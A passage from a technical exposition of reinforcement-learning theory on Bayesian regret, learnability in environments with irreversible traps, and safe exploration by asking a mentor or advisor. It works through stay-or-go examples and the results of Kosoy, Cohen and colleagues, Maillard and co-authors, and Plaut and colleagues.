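where the sum runs over all the candidates and the values are the discounted, normalised ones used so far. If an environment has a probability of 1%, a disaster there adds 1% of its cost.

### The floor under the best policy

The sum splits into two averages:

BReg(π, w) = Σ w(μ)V\*(μ) − Σ w(μ)V(π, μ)

The first is the reward an agent could expect if it knew the true environment before its first step. The second is the expected reward of policy π without that knowledge. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, define regret this way for a gambler choosing between two coins, one of which may be biased in an unknown direction.

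Only the second average depends on π, so the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the one with the highest expected reward under the prior. Theorists call this policy Bayes-optimal.

It does matter for interpreting the score. A Bayes-optimal agent does as well as any agent with its prior could, but its Bayesian regret can still be well above zero because the comparator has information that the agent lacks. This remainder is the floor, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. It is the most reward the agent should be willing to give up to learn the truth before it starts. In most learning problems the agent can get that information by trying things out, with little loss of reward, but it can't when the only informative experiment is irreversible.

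### Stay or go at known odds

Let q be the prior probability of the good world G in the stay-or-go example, and let x again be the share of its discounted future that the agent stakes on going. Then

Expected value = 1/2 + (2q − 1)x/2

Bayesian regret = q(1 − x)/2 + (1 − q)x/2

Both are straight lines in x, so the best choice lies at one end. If q is above 1/2 the agent goes on the first step, and if q is below 1/2 it never goes. The hedges that did well in the worst case, such as tossing a coin or waiting 69 steps, have a Bayesian regret of about 1/4 whatever q is. The minimum Bayesian regret is min(q, 1 − q)/2, which doesn't depend on γ, so a longer horizon doesn't lower it.

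| Prior probability of G | Bayes-optimal choice | Floor | Chance of ending in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | stay | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.49 | stay | 0.245 | 0 |
| 0.51 | go | 0.245 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | go | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | go | 0.005 | 0.01 |

At q = 0.6, an informed agent could expect a reward of 0.8. Without that information, the expected reward is 0.6 for going and 0.5 for staying, so the agent goes and accepts a 40% chance of permanent ruin. The rows near q = 1/2 are more uncomfortable, because at q = 0.51 the agent takes a 49% risk of the trap to raise its expected reward from 0.50 to 0.51.

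Whether that is reckless depends on what the rewards represent. If staying gave a reward of 0.99 instead of 1/2, the agent would go only if q exceeded 0.99. At q = 0.6 it would stay, with a regret floor of 0.006, because it would have little to gain by going.

The floor is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals the minimax regret of 1/4 from the first section. No prior gives a higher floor, because a policy's average regret over worlds can't exceed its maximum regret over them.

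### What a way back is worth

Hirling and colleagues study a case with the same structure as stay-or-go but without the irreversibility. A gambler repeatedly chooses between two coins. One is fair, so the gambler learns nothing by tossing it. The other is biased, but the gambler doesn't know whether the bias is towards winning or losing. They test a rule called information-directed sampling, which weighs the immediate loss from a choice against the information gained. Its total regret grows only logarithmically with the horizon. In a second case, where both coins' results are equally informative about which coin is better, total regret stays bounded. In both cases, the average regret per toss shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

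In the extreme version of the first case, the second coin either always wins or always loses, which is stay-or-go with the option to return. A single try reveals which coin it is, and in the bad world the agent loses 1/2 on one step, or 0.005 of normalised value at γ = 0.99. The agent should therefore try it if the probability of G exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1 in 101. At q = 0.6 the floor is 0.002 if the agent can return and 0.2 if it can't. The agent starts with the same uncertainty in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from being unable to return.

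The floor also depends on whether the theorist models uncertainty as ignorance about which environment the agent is in or as chance within a single environment. Kosoy illustrates this with two buttons, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. If a fair coin inside the world decides which is which, there is only one environment, and it contains no trap. We can likewise merge G and B into a single world in which a hidden lottery decides, at the moment the agent goes, whether it gets heaven (60%) or hell (40%). Even the comparator can't know the result in advance, so going is optimal and has zero regret. The agent behaves as before and runs the same 40% risk of hell, but its Bayesian regret falls from 0.2 to 0. Zero Bayesian regret therefore shows only that the agent lost nothing by not knowing what the comparator knew, and is no evidence that the agent is safe.

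### Which classes of worlds an agent can learn

A floor that disappears as the agent looks further ahead is less worrying than one that stays. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an exposition of this theory, builds its definition of learnability on the difference. Take one policy π_γ for each discount factor. The family learns a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

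Reg(π_γ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1

and the class is learnable if some family learns it. For a countable class, this is the same as requiring Bayesian regret to vanish, under any prior that gives every environment in the class a positive probability. One direction is simple arithmetic. An environment's own regret, multiplied by its prior probability, is one of the terms in the sum and no term is negative, so

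Reg(π, μ) ≤ BReg(π, w)/w(μ)

If the Bayesian regret goes to zero, the regret in each environment must too. With N equally likely environments, the bound on regret in each one is N times the bound on Bayesian regret, as Kosoy notes about her own bound. For an unlikely environment, the guarantee can be much weaker than the average suggests. A Bayesian regret of 0.0001 guarantees only that regret is at most 0.1 in an environment with a prior probability of one in a thousand.

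*Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* also proves that if any family of policies can learn a countable class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it too. Suppose some family has vanishing regret in each environment. Its Bayesian regret then vanishes as well. For each γ, the Bayes-optimal policy has Bayesian regret at least as low, so its Bayesian regret also vanishes, and by the inequality above, so does its regret in each environment. In the 2017 essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy describes the result as a "frequentist" justification for Bayesian agents, because it turns good average performance into good performance in every environment of the class.

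Learnable classes include all bandit problems and all worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, even if it can't observe the state directly. Stay-or-go is unlearnable because its regret has the same lower bound for every γ. The pair of heaven-and-hell worlds is also unlearnable. Any class that contains an unlearnable pair is unlearnable, so the class of all computable environments is too. The 2017 essay proves that every unlearnable countable class has a finite unlearnable subset.

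### Is learnability the right standard?

In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, by Steven Byrnes, Kosoy claims that a reinforcement learning algorithm is reasonable only if it has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. Byrnes had doubted whether future learners would reason in a Bayesian way at all, but her claim doesn't require them to, because an algorithm can meet this condition without storing probabilities. She believes that deep reinforcement learning meets it, though nobody yet knows how to write down its prior or how fast its regret falls.

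The standard would exclude very little if the word "natural" did not restrict the prior. A class with only one environment is always learnable, so an agent that stays forever has zero Bayesian regret under a prior that is certain of B.

Since the class of all environments isn't learnable, Kosoy concludes that a theory of intelligence has to assume something about the world. One critic of her research agenda argued instead that an agent facing the two buttons shouldn't rule out either world, and should give up the guarantee and maximise expected reward under a well-chosen prior. Kosoy replied that being merely good on average wouldn't explain why intelligence works in so many different settings, including ones it didn't evolve for. She added that Bayes-optimal behaviour is hard to compute when traps are possible, even with a handful of small candidate worlds. The critic answered the first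 objection by pointing out that many priors arise during evolution and those that work survive.

The critic's position seems stronger as advice to an agent that already faces a possible trap. In stay-or-go, no family of policies learns the class, so learnability can't distinguish a prudent agent from a foolish one, but expected reward can. At q = 0.05, staying maximizes expected reward, and its Bayesian regret of 0.025 is the lowest available.

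The distinction matters because some good learners, such as the critic's example of Thompson sampling, aren't Bayes-optimal. A Thompson sampler that gave a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial would start one with a probability of 5% in each learning period. Kosoy expected that a suitable learner would discard that hypothesis before acting on it. In stay-or-go the learner can't do this, because staying provides no evidence. A Thompson sampler with q = 0.05 that resamples every 69 steps has a Bayesian regret of 0.068 at γ = 0.99, nearly three times the floor. In B, it is certain to enter the trap eventually.

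### A fixed policy, or one built for its horizon

The definition of learnability allows a different policy for each discount factor. A reader of the 2017 essay overlooked this, and the resulting exchange shows what difference it makes.

In the essay, an agent can hand decisions to an advisor who usually chooses well but takes every available action with some small probability. A reader, Tom, objected that such an advisor must sometimes enter a trap, since a trap has only a finite cost. The agent therefore has a positive probability of permanent loss, which makes its regret linear.

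Kosoy agreed in the case of a single policy used for every horizon. If such a policy has a fixed probability p of entering a trap, its regret over t steps is at least of order pt. But her theorem is about policies that depend on t. With a longer horizon, the agent consults its advisor more often and has a smaller probability p(t) of entering a trap. The regret from traps is then of order p(t)·t, which is sublinear as long as p(t) goes to zero. For example, if p(t) were 1/√t, the agent would have a 10% chance of entering a trap over 100 steps but only a 0.1% chance over a million.

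A small change to stay-or-go shows how much depends on this. Suppose that on every step the agent stays, it sees a light that is green with probability 3/4 in G and 1/4 in B, and otherwise red. It goes once greens outnumber reds by k. In G this takes 2k steps on average, so its regret there is at most k(1 − γ). In B the greens may never get that far ahead, and the probability that they ever do is 1/3ᵏ. Regret in B is therefore at most half of that. An agent that demands a larger lead when its horizon is longer does well in both worlds:

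| γ | Required lead k | Regret in G, at most | Regret in B, at most | Chance of ever entering the trap in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 1 in 81 |
| 0.999 | 6 | 0.006 | 0.0007 | 1 in 729 |
| 0.9999 | 8 | 0.0008 | 0.00008 | 1 in 6,561 |

Regret goes to zero in both columns, so the class is learnable. If an agent kept k = 4 for every horizon, its regret in B would rise towards 1/162 as γ approaches 1. No other fixed rule avoids this problem. Any finite run of lights that would lead the agent to go in G can also occur in B, so a policy that ever goes in G has a fixed, positive chance of going in B.

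So Tom's argument holds for fixed policies and Kosoy's theorem for tuned ones. Tuning requires the designer to know the horizon in advance. Kosoy acknowledges this limitation in her later algorithm for delegating to an advisor, which is not "anytime" because its parameters depend on the target discount factor. Tuning also helps only if the agent can learn by being cautious. Without the lights, waiting longer does not lower the regret floor.

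### An agent that explores, then stops

Bayes-optimal agents explore only while they expect exploring to increase their discounted reward. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before step i and 1 from step i onwards, and the agent doesn't know i. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 always gives 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i from 0 upwards. The discount factor is 0.9.

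On the first step, action 1 pays with probability 1/4. If it does, the agent repeats it forever, for a value of 1. If not, it has lost one step and can go back to action 0, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying once is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

compared with 0.5 for never trying. A Bayes-optimal agent must explore early in its life.

Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. That rules out every i up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. If the agent tries again later, it gets at most 0.45 in the world where action 1 never pays, and at most 1 in all the others. The value of another attempt is therefore no more than

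(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The same holds for every later step, so the agent never tries again. If the true i is 200, it will collect 1/2 forever while 1 is available. It isn't asymptotically optimal, and it knows that there is about a 1% chance that it is missing something. Given their theorem about what happens to agents that never stop exploring, Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour.

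The example contains no trap. The agent stops because it loses half a point with each attempt and the chance of success has become too small. A more patient agent would keep trying for longer. By the same inequality, a single failure ends exploration if it comes at step 9 or later for γ = 0.9, step 99 or later for γ = 0.99, and step 999 or later for γ = 0.999.

This class is learnable. One family of agents that learns it tries action 1 just once, at a step that grows without limit as γ approaches 1 but is a shrinking fraction of the horizon. For any given i, a patient enough agent in this family tries action 1 after it has become rewarding, and early enough to lose almost nothing by waiting. Bayes-optimal agents therefore learn the class too, although each eventually stops experimenting. This is possible because learnability depends only on the share of its lifetime reward that an agent loses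 as the discount factor approaches 1. Asymptotic optimality requires endless experiments because it fixes the discount factor and lets time go to infinity, so an agent fails if it stops too soon in any environment.

### The price of ruin

Bayesian regret penalises entering a trap, but the penalty is the loss from the trap multiplied by its probability and by the remaining discount weight, and each of these can be small.

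The loss from a trap has an upper limit because rewards are bounded. In the comments on the 2017 essay, Kosoy was also asked whether an agent that always saw some chance of an infinitely bad action would ask its advisor forever. She answered that her framework contains no infinitely bad outcomes. A trap loses the agent a fixed amount of reward, so the agent can risk one if the probability is low enough. A designer who thinks a trap is far worse than anything the agent could gain can express this by giving ordinary life a reward near the top of the scale, as Ebtekar and Cohen do. If staying earns a reward of 0.999999, the agent will go only when the chance of the trap is below one in a million. But on any finite scale the agent will go if the chance is low enough, so a designer who rejects every such gamble needs a separate limit on the chance of catastrophe.

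Discounting further reduces how much late disasters add to Bayesian regret. Suppose q = 0.1, so that going is a trap with probability 90%, and γ = 0.99. An agent that stays for 1,000 steps and then goes has a Bayesian regret only 0.00002 above the floor. The exact Bayes-optimal agent would never do this, but theorems about learning algorithms usually give upper bounds on regret rather than prove exact optimality. A bound of 0.001 above the floor would allow this agent to enter a probable trap after ten horizons. As γ approaches 1, such a bound eventually rules out an agent whose delay stays at 1,000 steps, but not one whose delay grows faster than its horizon.

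### Priors that fear everything, and priors that miss the danger

All of these results are relative to the prior. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed how badly a prior can mislead a Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. Choose any computable policy that earns at least some reward, however poor it is. They construct a prior under which the Bayes-optimal agent follows that policy, because it believes that any deviation probably leads to hell. Since the agent never deviates, it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. They call such a prior dogmatic. (Confusingly, the two expositions of learnability call a prior "non-dogmatic" if it gives every environment a positive probability, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors meet that condition.)

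Suppose that the habitual policy earns 0.1 per step and that in the true world a different action would earn 1. The prior gives this world a probability of 1%, and gives 99% to a world that looks the same until the agent deviates and then gives no reward forever. Deviating has an expected value of 0.01, so the agent keeps to its habit. Its Bayesian regret is only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, but its regret in the true world is 0.9, the maximum that the inequality between the two allows. Kosoy calls this condition "Bayesian paranoia", and the 2017 essay presents it and falling into traps as the two dangers a learner has to steer between.

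The paranoid agent and an agent in stay-or-go with strong evidence for B both decline an untested action because they believe it would probably be ruinous. Only one of them is right, and neither can tell which by examining its prior. A rule that forced the paranoid agent to experiment would also force the other into the trap.

The opposite failure occurs when the prior leaves out the agent's actual world, because Bayesian regret then doesn't measure how well the agent does there. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that expects only slot machines. The agent plays a bad action until its observations break a particular regular pattern, then plays the good action forever. If the pattern alternates between two equally likely outcomes, the bad phase lasts two steps on average, so the agent has almost no regret on such a machine.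 In a world that alternates reliably, however, it plays the bad action forever. A fatal habit would likewise add little to the average regret if its trigger were rare enough.

The same exposition says that learning theory has no good account of what an agent should do when its world may contain traps, and calls this a serious limitation because the real world is full of traps. In 2017, Kosoy concluded that an agent's prior knowledge limits the reward it can guarantee. She therefore wanted a way for the designer to pass on to the agent what people already know about the dangers, without writing it all into the prior by hand.

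## Matching a mentor while asking fewer and fewer questions

A designer can pass on knowledge of dangers by letting the agent ask for help. Before any action, the agent may call on a mentor, who then chooses the action for it. An agent that asks on every step does exactly as well as its mentor, but never learns to work alone. An agent that never asks still has linear regret in at least one of two worlds that it can't tell apart. Because always asking gives zero regret relative to the mentor, theorists count the agent's queries as well as its regret.

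In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, an early version of their paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) require both regret and the number of requests for help to be sublinear in the number of steps T. As T grows, the agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks must both go to zero. The revised version mentions combining the two into a single score, but notes that it is unclear how to set the trade-off. Keeping them separate seems right, since a hospital and a warehouse would weigh an hour of a supervisor's time against an accident very differently.

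### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy calls this setting delegative reinforcement learning and the mentor an advisor. The advisor need not be good at the task. It is "ε-sane" if, in every state,

- it takes only safe actions, meaning those that don't lower the best long-run value still available, and
- it takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

With ε = 0.1, the advisor may waste almost nine steps in ten. In a slot-machine problem, where no arm does lasting harm, even an advisor that pulls arms at random is sane if ε is small enough. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, not the advisor, so an agent that always delegated to such an advisor would have linear regret. The agent therefore has to become better than its advisor.

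The agent knows the reward for each state and starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and keep it for T steps.
2. On each step, find the action that is optimal under this hypothesis.
3. Take the action if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, delegate.
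4. Update the probabilities using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the T steps it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates if no action passes.

Without steps 3 and 5, this would be Thompson sampling. Step 3 works because a sane advisor takes only safe actions, so an action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis is safe under all of them.

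The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice is informative. Kosoy shows that the expected information from each delegation is at least of order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so it can delegate only about ln N/(ηε) times. For N = 2, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this is 693, up to a constant factor.

For A actions, the agent's normalised regret, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most a constant times

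ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N/η) + (1 − γ)T ln N · (1/ε + A)/η²

where t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The terms account, in order, for the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, the cost of changing plans every T steps, the cost of following wrong hypotheses, and the cost of delegating. Lowering η reduces the first term but increases the last two. Raising T reduces the second but also increases the last two. Kosoy balances them by making η shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so that all four terms shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4).

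The number of delegations then grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except with a probability that vanishes as γ approaches 1. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the agent may ask ten times as many questions in total, so the rate per step falls to a thousandth.

The bound is useful only at long horizons. With two hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the factor multiplying (1 − γ)^(1/4) is about 5 if recoverable mistakes lose little reward. Even if Kosoy's unspecified constant were 1, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 would require a horizon of about 6 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, it would be about 10¹¹ times longer. These figures come from an upper bound, though, and an agent can do much better in simple cases.

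### Forty-four questions in stay-or-go

A sane advisor never goes in world B, where going is a trap. In world G, both actions are safe but going is optimal, so the advisor goes with probability above ε. A single "go" from the advisor therefore proves the world is G and also takes the agent to heaven. Each "stay" is weak evidence for B.

Let ε = 0.1. In G, the probability that 44 queries pass without a "go" is below 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.97%. After 44 such queries, an agent that started with even odds gives G a probability below 1%. If η = 0.01, it then discards G, stops asking and stays forever.

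Suppose that an agent asks on every step until the advisor goes or it has asked 44 times. This agent never enters the trap in B. At γ = 0.99, its regret is 0 in B and at most 0.044 in G. Without help, the lowest possible worst-case regret was 0.25, and an agent that achieved it had at least an even chance of entering the trap in B.

A longer horizon reduces the regret from the delay but not the regret from giving up too soon. If the advisor in G goes with a probability barely above 0.1, the agent has nearly a 1% chance of missing heaven permanently, so its regret stays near 0.005 however close γ is to 1. Allowing 88 queries lowers that regret to about 0.00005. As with the coloured light in the previous section, the agent must require more evidence when it has more to lose.

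An agent that wrongly discards G loses heaven but stays out of hell. The coloured light can instead lead it to wrongly discard B. The light is green with probability 3/4 in G and 1/4 in B, so evidence for G can now build up without a "go" from the advisor. Starting from even odds with η = 0.01, the agent discards B once greens outnumber reds by five, or by more if the advisor has already chosen to stay a few times. With a lead of five and no queries, B has probability 1/244. The agent then goes without asking, which puts it in the trap if the world is B.

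The chance of this in B is at most 1 in 243. Kosoy describes discarding hypotheses as a way to let the agent take "calculated risks", and shows that the chance of discarding the truth is at most η(N − 1), which is 1% here. An agent that discarded nothing would never run this risk, but it would have to ask whenever it drew G instead of going on its own, because no finite run of greens reduces the probability of B to zero. Since η shrinks as the horizon grows, the permitted risk shrinks too.

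### Mentee leaves the exploring to somebody else

Kosoy's theorem covers a finite list of worlds with finitely many states. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every computable environment, the same class in which asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Their agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward according to its Bayesian beliefs when it acts for itself. It explores by handing control to its mentor.

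Mentee decides when to explore much as Inq does, except that it has a second prior, over the policies that the mentor might be following. For every length m, it estimates how much its beliefs about both the world and the mentor would change if the mentor took over for m steps. It hands over with probability

β = Σₘ Σₖ [1/(m²(m + 1))] · min(1, (c/m) · IG(m, k))

where k runs from 0 to m − 1. IG(m, k) is the information Mentee expected, k steps ago, from m steps of mentoring, and the constant c sets how readily it asks. The weights add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. Estimates from recent steps are included so that, when Mentee hands over in order to learn something that takes m steps, the mentor has some chance of remaining in control for all of them.

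Cohen and colleagues illustrate expected information gain with a slot machine whose arms pay out at unknown rates. Their formulas give an expected gain of about 0.28 bits for the first pull of an arm the agent knows nothing about. After 100 pulls, half of them wins, the expected gain from the next pull falls to about 0.007 bits.

If the effective horizon is bounded, Mentee has two guarantees, both with probability 1:

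β → 0

lim inf [V(Mentee, μ | hₜ) − V(mentor, μ | hₜ)] ≥ 0

Mentee therefore asks on a vanishing share of steps and eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. As with BayesExp, there is only a finite amount to learn, so β tends to zero. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what it would earn by following either the mentor or its own plan. It chooses its own plan only if it expects to earn at least as much. Unlike an agent that only imitates, Mentee can do better than its mentor. But the theorem gives no rate for either limit, so a designer can't use it to estimate the number of queries in the first million steps.

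Both values in the second guarantee start from hₜ, the history that Mentee itself produced, so the guarantee compares a trapped Mentee with a mentor in the same trap. If the mentor always stays in B, an agent that leaves B on the first step satisfies the guarantee, and so does one that stays forever. The guarantee therefore allows disaster but doesn't require it, as asymptotic optimality does.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only Mentee's exploration to be safe, and only if the mentor is safe. Mentee could still generalise badly from what it has learned and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

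In the grid experiment, Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Its mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee's only information about the mentor was that it chose evenly among some of the four directions in each of the 100 cells. That allows 15 possibilities per cell and 15¹⁰⁰ policies in total, which Mentee could handle by treating each cell separately. Mentee also received more reward on average than its mentor, and handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (±2.5 percentage points).

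A mentor that wanders at random is easy to beat once the agent finds a reward dispenser, so comparing Mentee with the other agents is more informative than comparing it with the mentor. Mentee's advantage over those agents came from the mentor's extensive knowledge of which places to avoid, even though the mentor knew nothing about how to earn rewards. Asking still had a drawback, because the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser, and Mentee's approximate planning made it slow to return. Cohen and colleagues also report that Mentee's probability of asking fell slowly.

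### Asking what would happen

A helper can be useful without demonstrating good behaviour. Maillard and co-authors (2019) let the learner name a policy and request a roll-out, a record of what happens when that policy runs. In stay-or-go, one roll-out of "go" would reveal which world the agent is in. The helper must be able to find out the consequences of a wrong action without ruining the agent, perhaps in a simulator, but doesn't need to know the right one.

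*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* gives an algorithm whose "active regret" is of order √T in a large class of multichain MDPs, using only about log T steps of roll-out. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so even with a large constant this would be a small share of a million steps. The algorithm also did better than the standard methods R-Max and UCRL in a few illustrative grid worlds.

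These rates look much better than Kosoy's, but Plaut and colleagues point out that the regret bound also depends on a number that varies between environments and roughly measures how much an agent can lose through one action. In the worst case this makes the bound linear. For example, if the bound is c√T, then with c = 1,000 and a million steps it equals a million, which is the most that any agent could lose. The problem is most serious near traps, where the loss from one action grows with the time remaining.

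### Running the agent and the mentor separately

Plaut and colleagues want a bound that stays sublinear however costly an action may be. Their mentor follows a fixed policy πᵐ, which need not be optimal. Let sₜ be the agent's state at step t, aₜ its action, and sₜᵐ the state that the mentor would have reached by acting alone from the same starting point. The regret is

E[Σₜ r(sₜᵐ, πᵐ(sₜᵐ)) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

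This criterion measures the agent's regret from the start, relative to the mentor. The agent never sees its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The proof adds and subtracts the reward for taking the mentor's action in each of the agent's states. This splits the regret into two parts:

State-based regret = E[Σₜ r(sₜᵐ, πᵐ(sₜᵐ)) − Σₜ r(sₜ, πᵐ(sₜ))]

Action-based regret = E[Σₜ r(sₜ, πᵐ(sₜ)) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

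State-based regret measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and action-based regret measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. Suppose that in B the mentor always stays and the agent goes immediately. The action-based regret is 1/2, because after the first step the mentor's action would earn nothing either. The state-based regret is (T − 1)/2. Standard regret in online learning, which is also 1/2 for this agent, omits the state-based part and therefore almost all the harm.

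To bound both parts, the revised version of the paper uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to the next:

1. **From full feedback to a few queries.** Take an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and is told the right answer after every step. Let it query on each step with probability k/T instead, and learn only from those answers. The bound on its errors becomes T/k times the bound for k steps with full feedback. If the original algorithm makes at most 5 errors, then with about 10,000 queries in a million steps the new one makes at most 500 on average.
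2. **From few errors to little irreversible damage.** Follow the prediction only if the current state is close to one where the agent asked for help and the mentor took the same action. Otherwise, ask. Under an assumption called local generalisation, the remaining errors do so little harm that the total damage goes to zero as T grows.
3. **From little damage to high reward.** The algorithm stays the same. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on total damage.

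The last reduction works because the total damage limits how much the agent's probabilities of being in various states can differ from the mentor's. If the bound on damage is 0.001, the agent is never more than 0.1 percentage points more likely than the mentor to be in any set of bad states. Over a million steps, it loses at most about 1,000 units of reward.

Safe agents do not always get high reward. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that stays safe by never moving. Their theorem holds because the agent has to avoid damage without knowing what counts as damage. The same behaviour must be nearly as safe as the mentor's under every definition of catastrophe the model allows, which is possible only if the agent stays very close to what the mentor does.

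### What the guarantee costs

In the final theorem, regret and queries are both of order T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Before constants and other factors, this gives:

| Dimensions n | T = 1 million | Share of T | T = 1 billion | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 5.6 million | 0.6% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 32 million | 3.2% |
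| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 390 million | 39% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% | 902 million | 90% |

With ten dimensions, the share falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. The regret bound also contains a logarithm of T, which is about 14 at a million steps. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound for two dimensions would then exceed the number of steps, so it would guarantee nothing.

Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The exponent comes from the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space. They suggest that, with an initial set of recorded data, the algorithm might not need to cover the whole space with queries. For now the theorem is best read as a proof, the first by their account, that the goal is achievable at all in multichain MDPs with traps.

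That claim depends on how one reads Kosoy's earlier result. Without normalisation, her regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), which is sublinear in the horizon 1/(1 − γ). Plaut and colleagues reply that a discounted bound doesn't show how regret changes over time, and in particular doesn't guarantee that the average regret per step goes to zero. They have a point, because discounting gives a late disaster almost no weight, whereas their own sum weights all T steps equally.

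However, their agent also needs to know its horizon, because the algorithm's settings depend on T. They state that standard doubling tricks remove this requirement. The agent would run the algorithm for a short phase, then for one twice as long, and so on. This is less convincing for irreversible damage than for prediction errors. The bound on damage is largest for the shortest phases, so the sum of the bounds over all phases doesn't go to zero as the run gets longer. Multiplying that sum by T no longer gives a sublinear regret bound. Kosoy's exchange with Tom about fixed and tuned policies centered on the same difficulty.

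### Mentors who are too timid, or not safe

All these guarantees depend on the mentor, and a poor mentor affects them in different ways. Suppose the mentor is too timid and always stays, even in G. An agent that copies it has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' definition, although it earns T/2 less than it would by going at once. Kosoy's definition excludes this mentor, because a sane advisor must sometimes take the optimal action. If a designer used the mentor anyway and assumed ε = 0.1, the agent would discard G after 44 queries and permanently miss heaven.

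The designer could assume a smaller ε to allow for a mentor who rarely goes. The agent would need 459 queries for ε = 0.01, and 4,603 for ε = 0.001, to keep the chance of missing every "go" in G below 1%. If the mentor never goes, no number of queries is enough.

A mentor who sometimes makes fatal mistakes is worse. Suppose that the mentor in B accidentally goes, and so triggers the trap, on 1% of queries. An agent that asks up to 44 times then has a 36% chance of ending in the trap, and one that asks up to 459 times has a 99% chance. Asking more often protects the agent from its own ignorance but exposes it to the mentor's mistakes. Kosoy's theorem excludes such mentors by assuming that every action they take is safe.

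Plaut and colleagues define regret relative to any mentor, including one who, in B, deliberately chooses to go. That mentor ends up in the trap, so an agent that follows the mentor has zero regret. An agent that stayed would do better than the mentor and have negative regret, so an agent can meet the criterion whether or not it enters the trap. But an algorithm built to predict the mentor's actions, and which never sees rewards, would learn to go.

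Cohen and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a mentor they can trust to avoid the failures they fear most, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. The mentor could also be an existing program that is safe but mediocre, since Mentee may learn to outperform it. If the mentor can recognise dangerous actions, Cohen and colleagues would rather let the agent act and have the mentor block those actions, because this interferes least with an otherwise successful agent. They doubt that blocking would be enough in complex environments. A mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it. An agent that hands over control also benefits from the mentor's habit of avoiding such sequences.

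A designer can also replace the live mentor with a fixed policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent falls back on a policy supplied in advance whenever it is too uncertain about how its environment works. Its total regret over a series of episodes is sublinear, and it respects a safety constraint throughout. The proof separates the reward lost by handing control to the fallback policy from the reward lost by planning with an imperfect model. Falling back takes up nobody's time, so the number of queries no longer matters in itself, but an overcautious fallback policy still adds to the regret each time the agent uses it.

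## Counting the chance of catastrophe separately from lost reward

With a mentor's help, an agent can keep its total loss growing more slowly than the number of steps. This guarantee is useful when the loss is lost reward, because an agent with a small average loss does nearly as well as its mentor, but it is far too weak when the loss is the probability of being destroyed. Suppose the total loss over T = 1,000,000 steps is √T, or 1,000, which averages 0.001 per step. If the agent has a 0.001 probability of being destroyed at each step, its probability of surviving all million steps is 0.999^1,000,000, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 430 zeros after the decimal point. For a 99% chance of survival, the average risk per step can be at most about one in 100 million.

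### Multiplying the chances of survival

In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply payoffs instead of adding them. On each step the agent receives an input xₜ, which describes its situation, and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who follows a fixed policy πᵐ. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, even if the risks on different steps are related. Regret is the difference between two such products:

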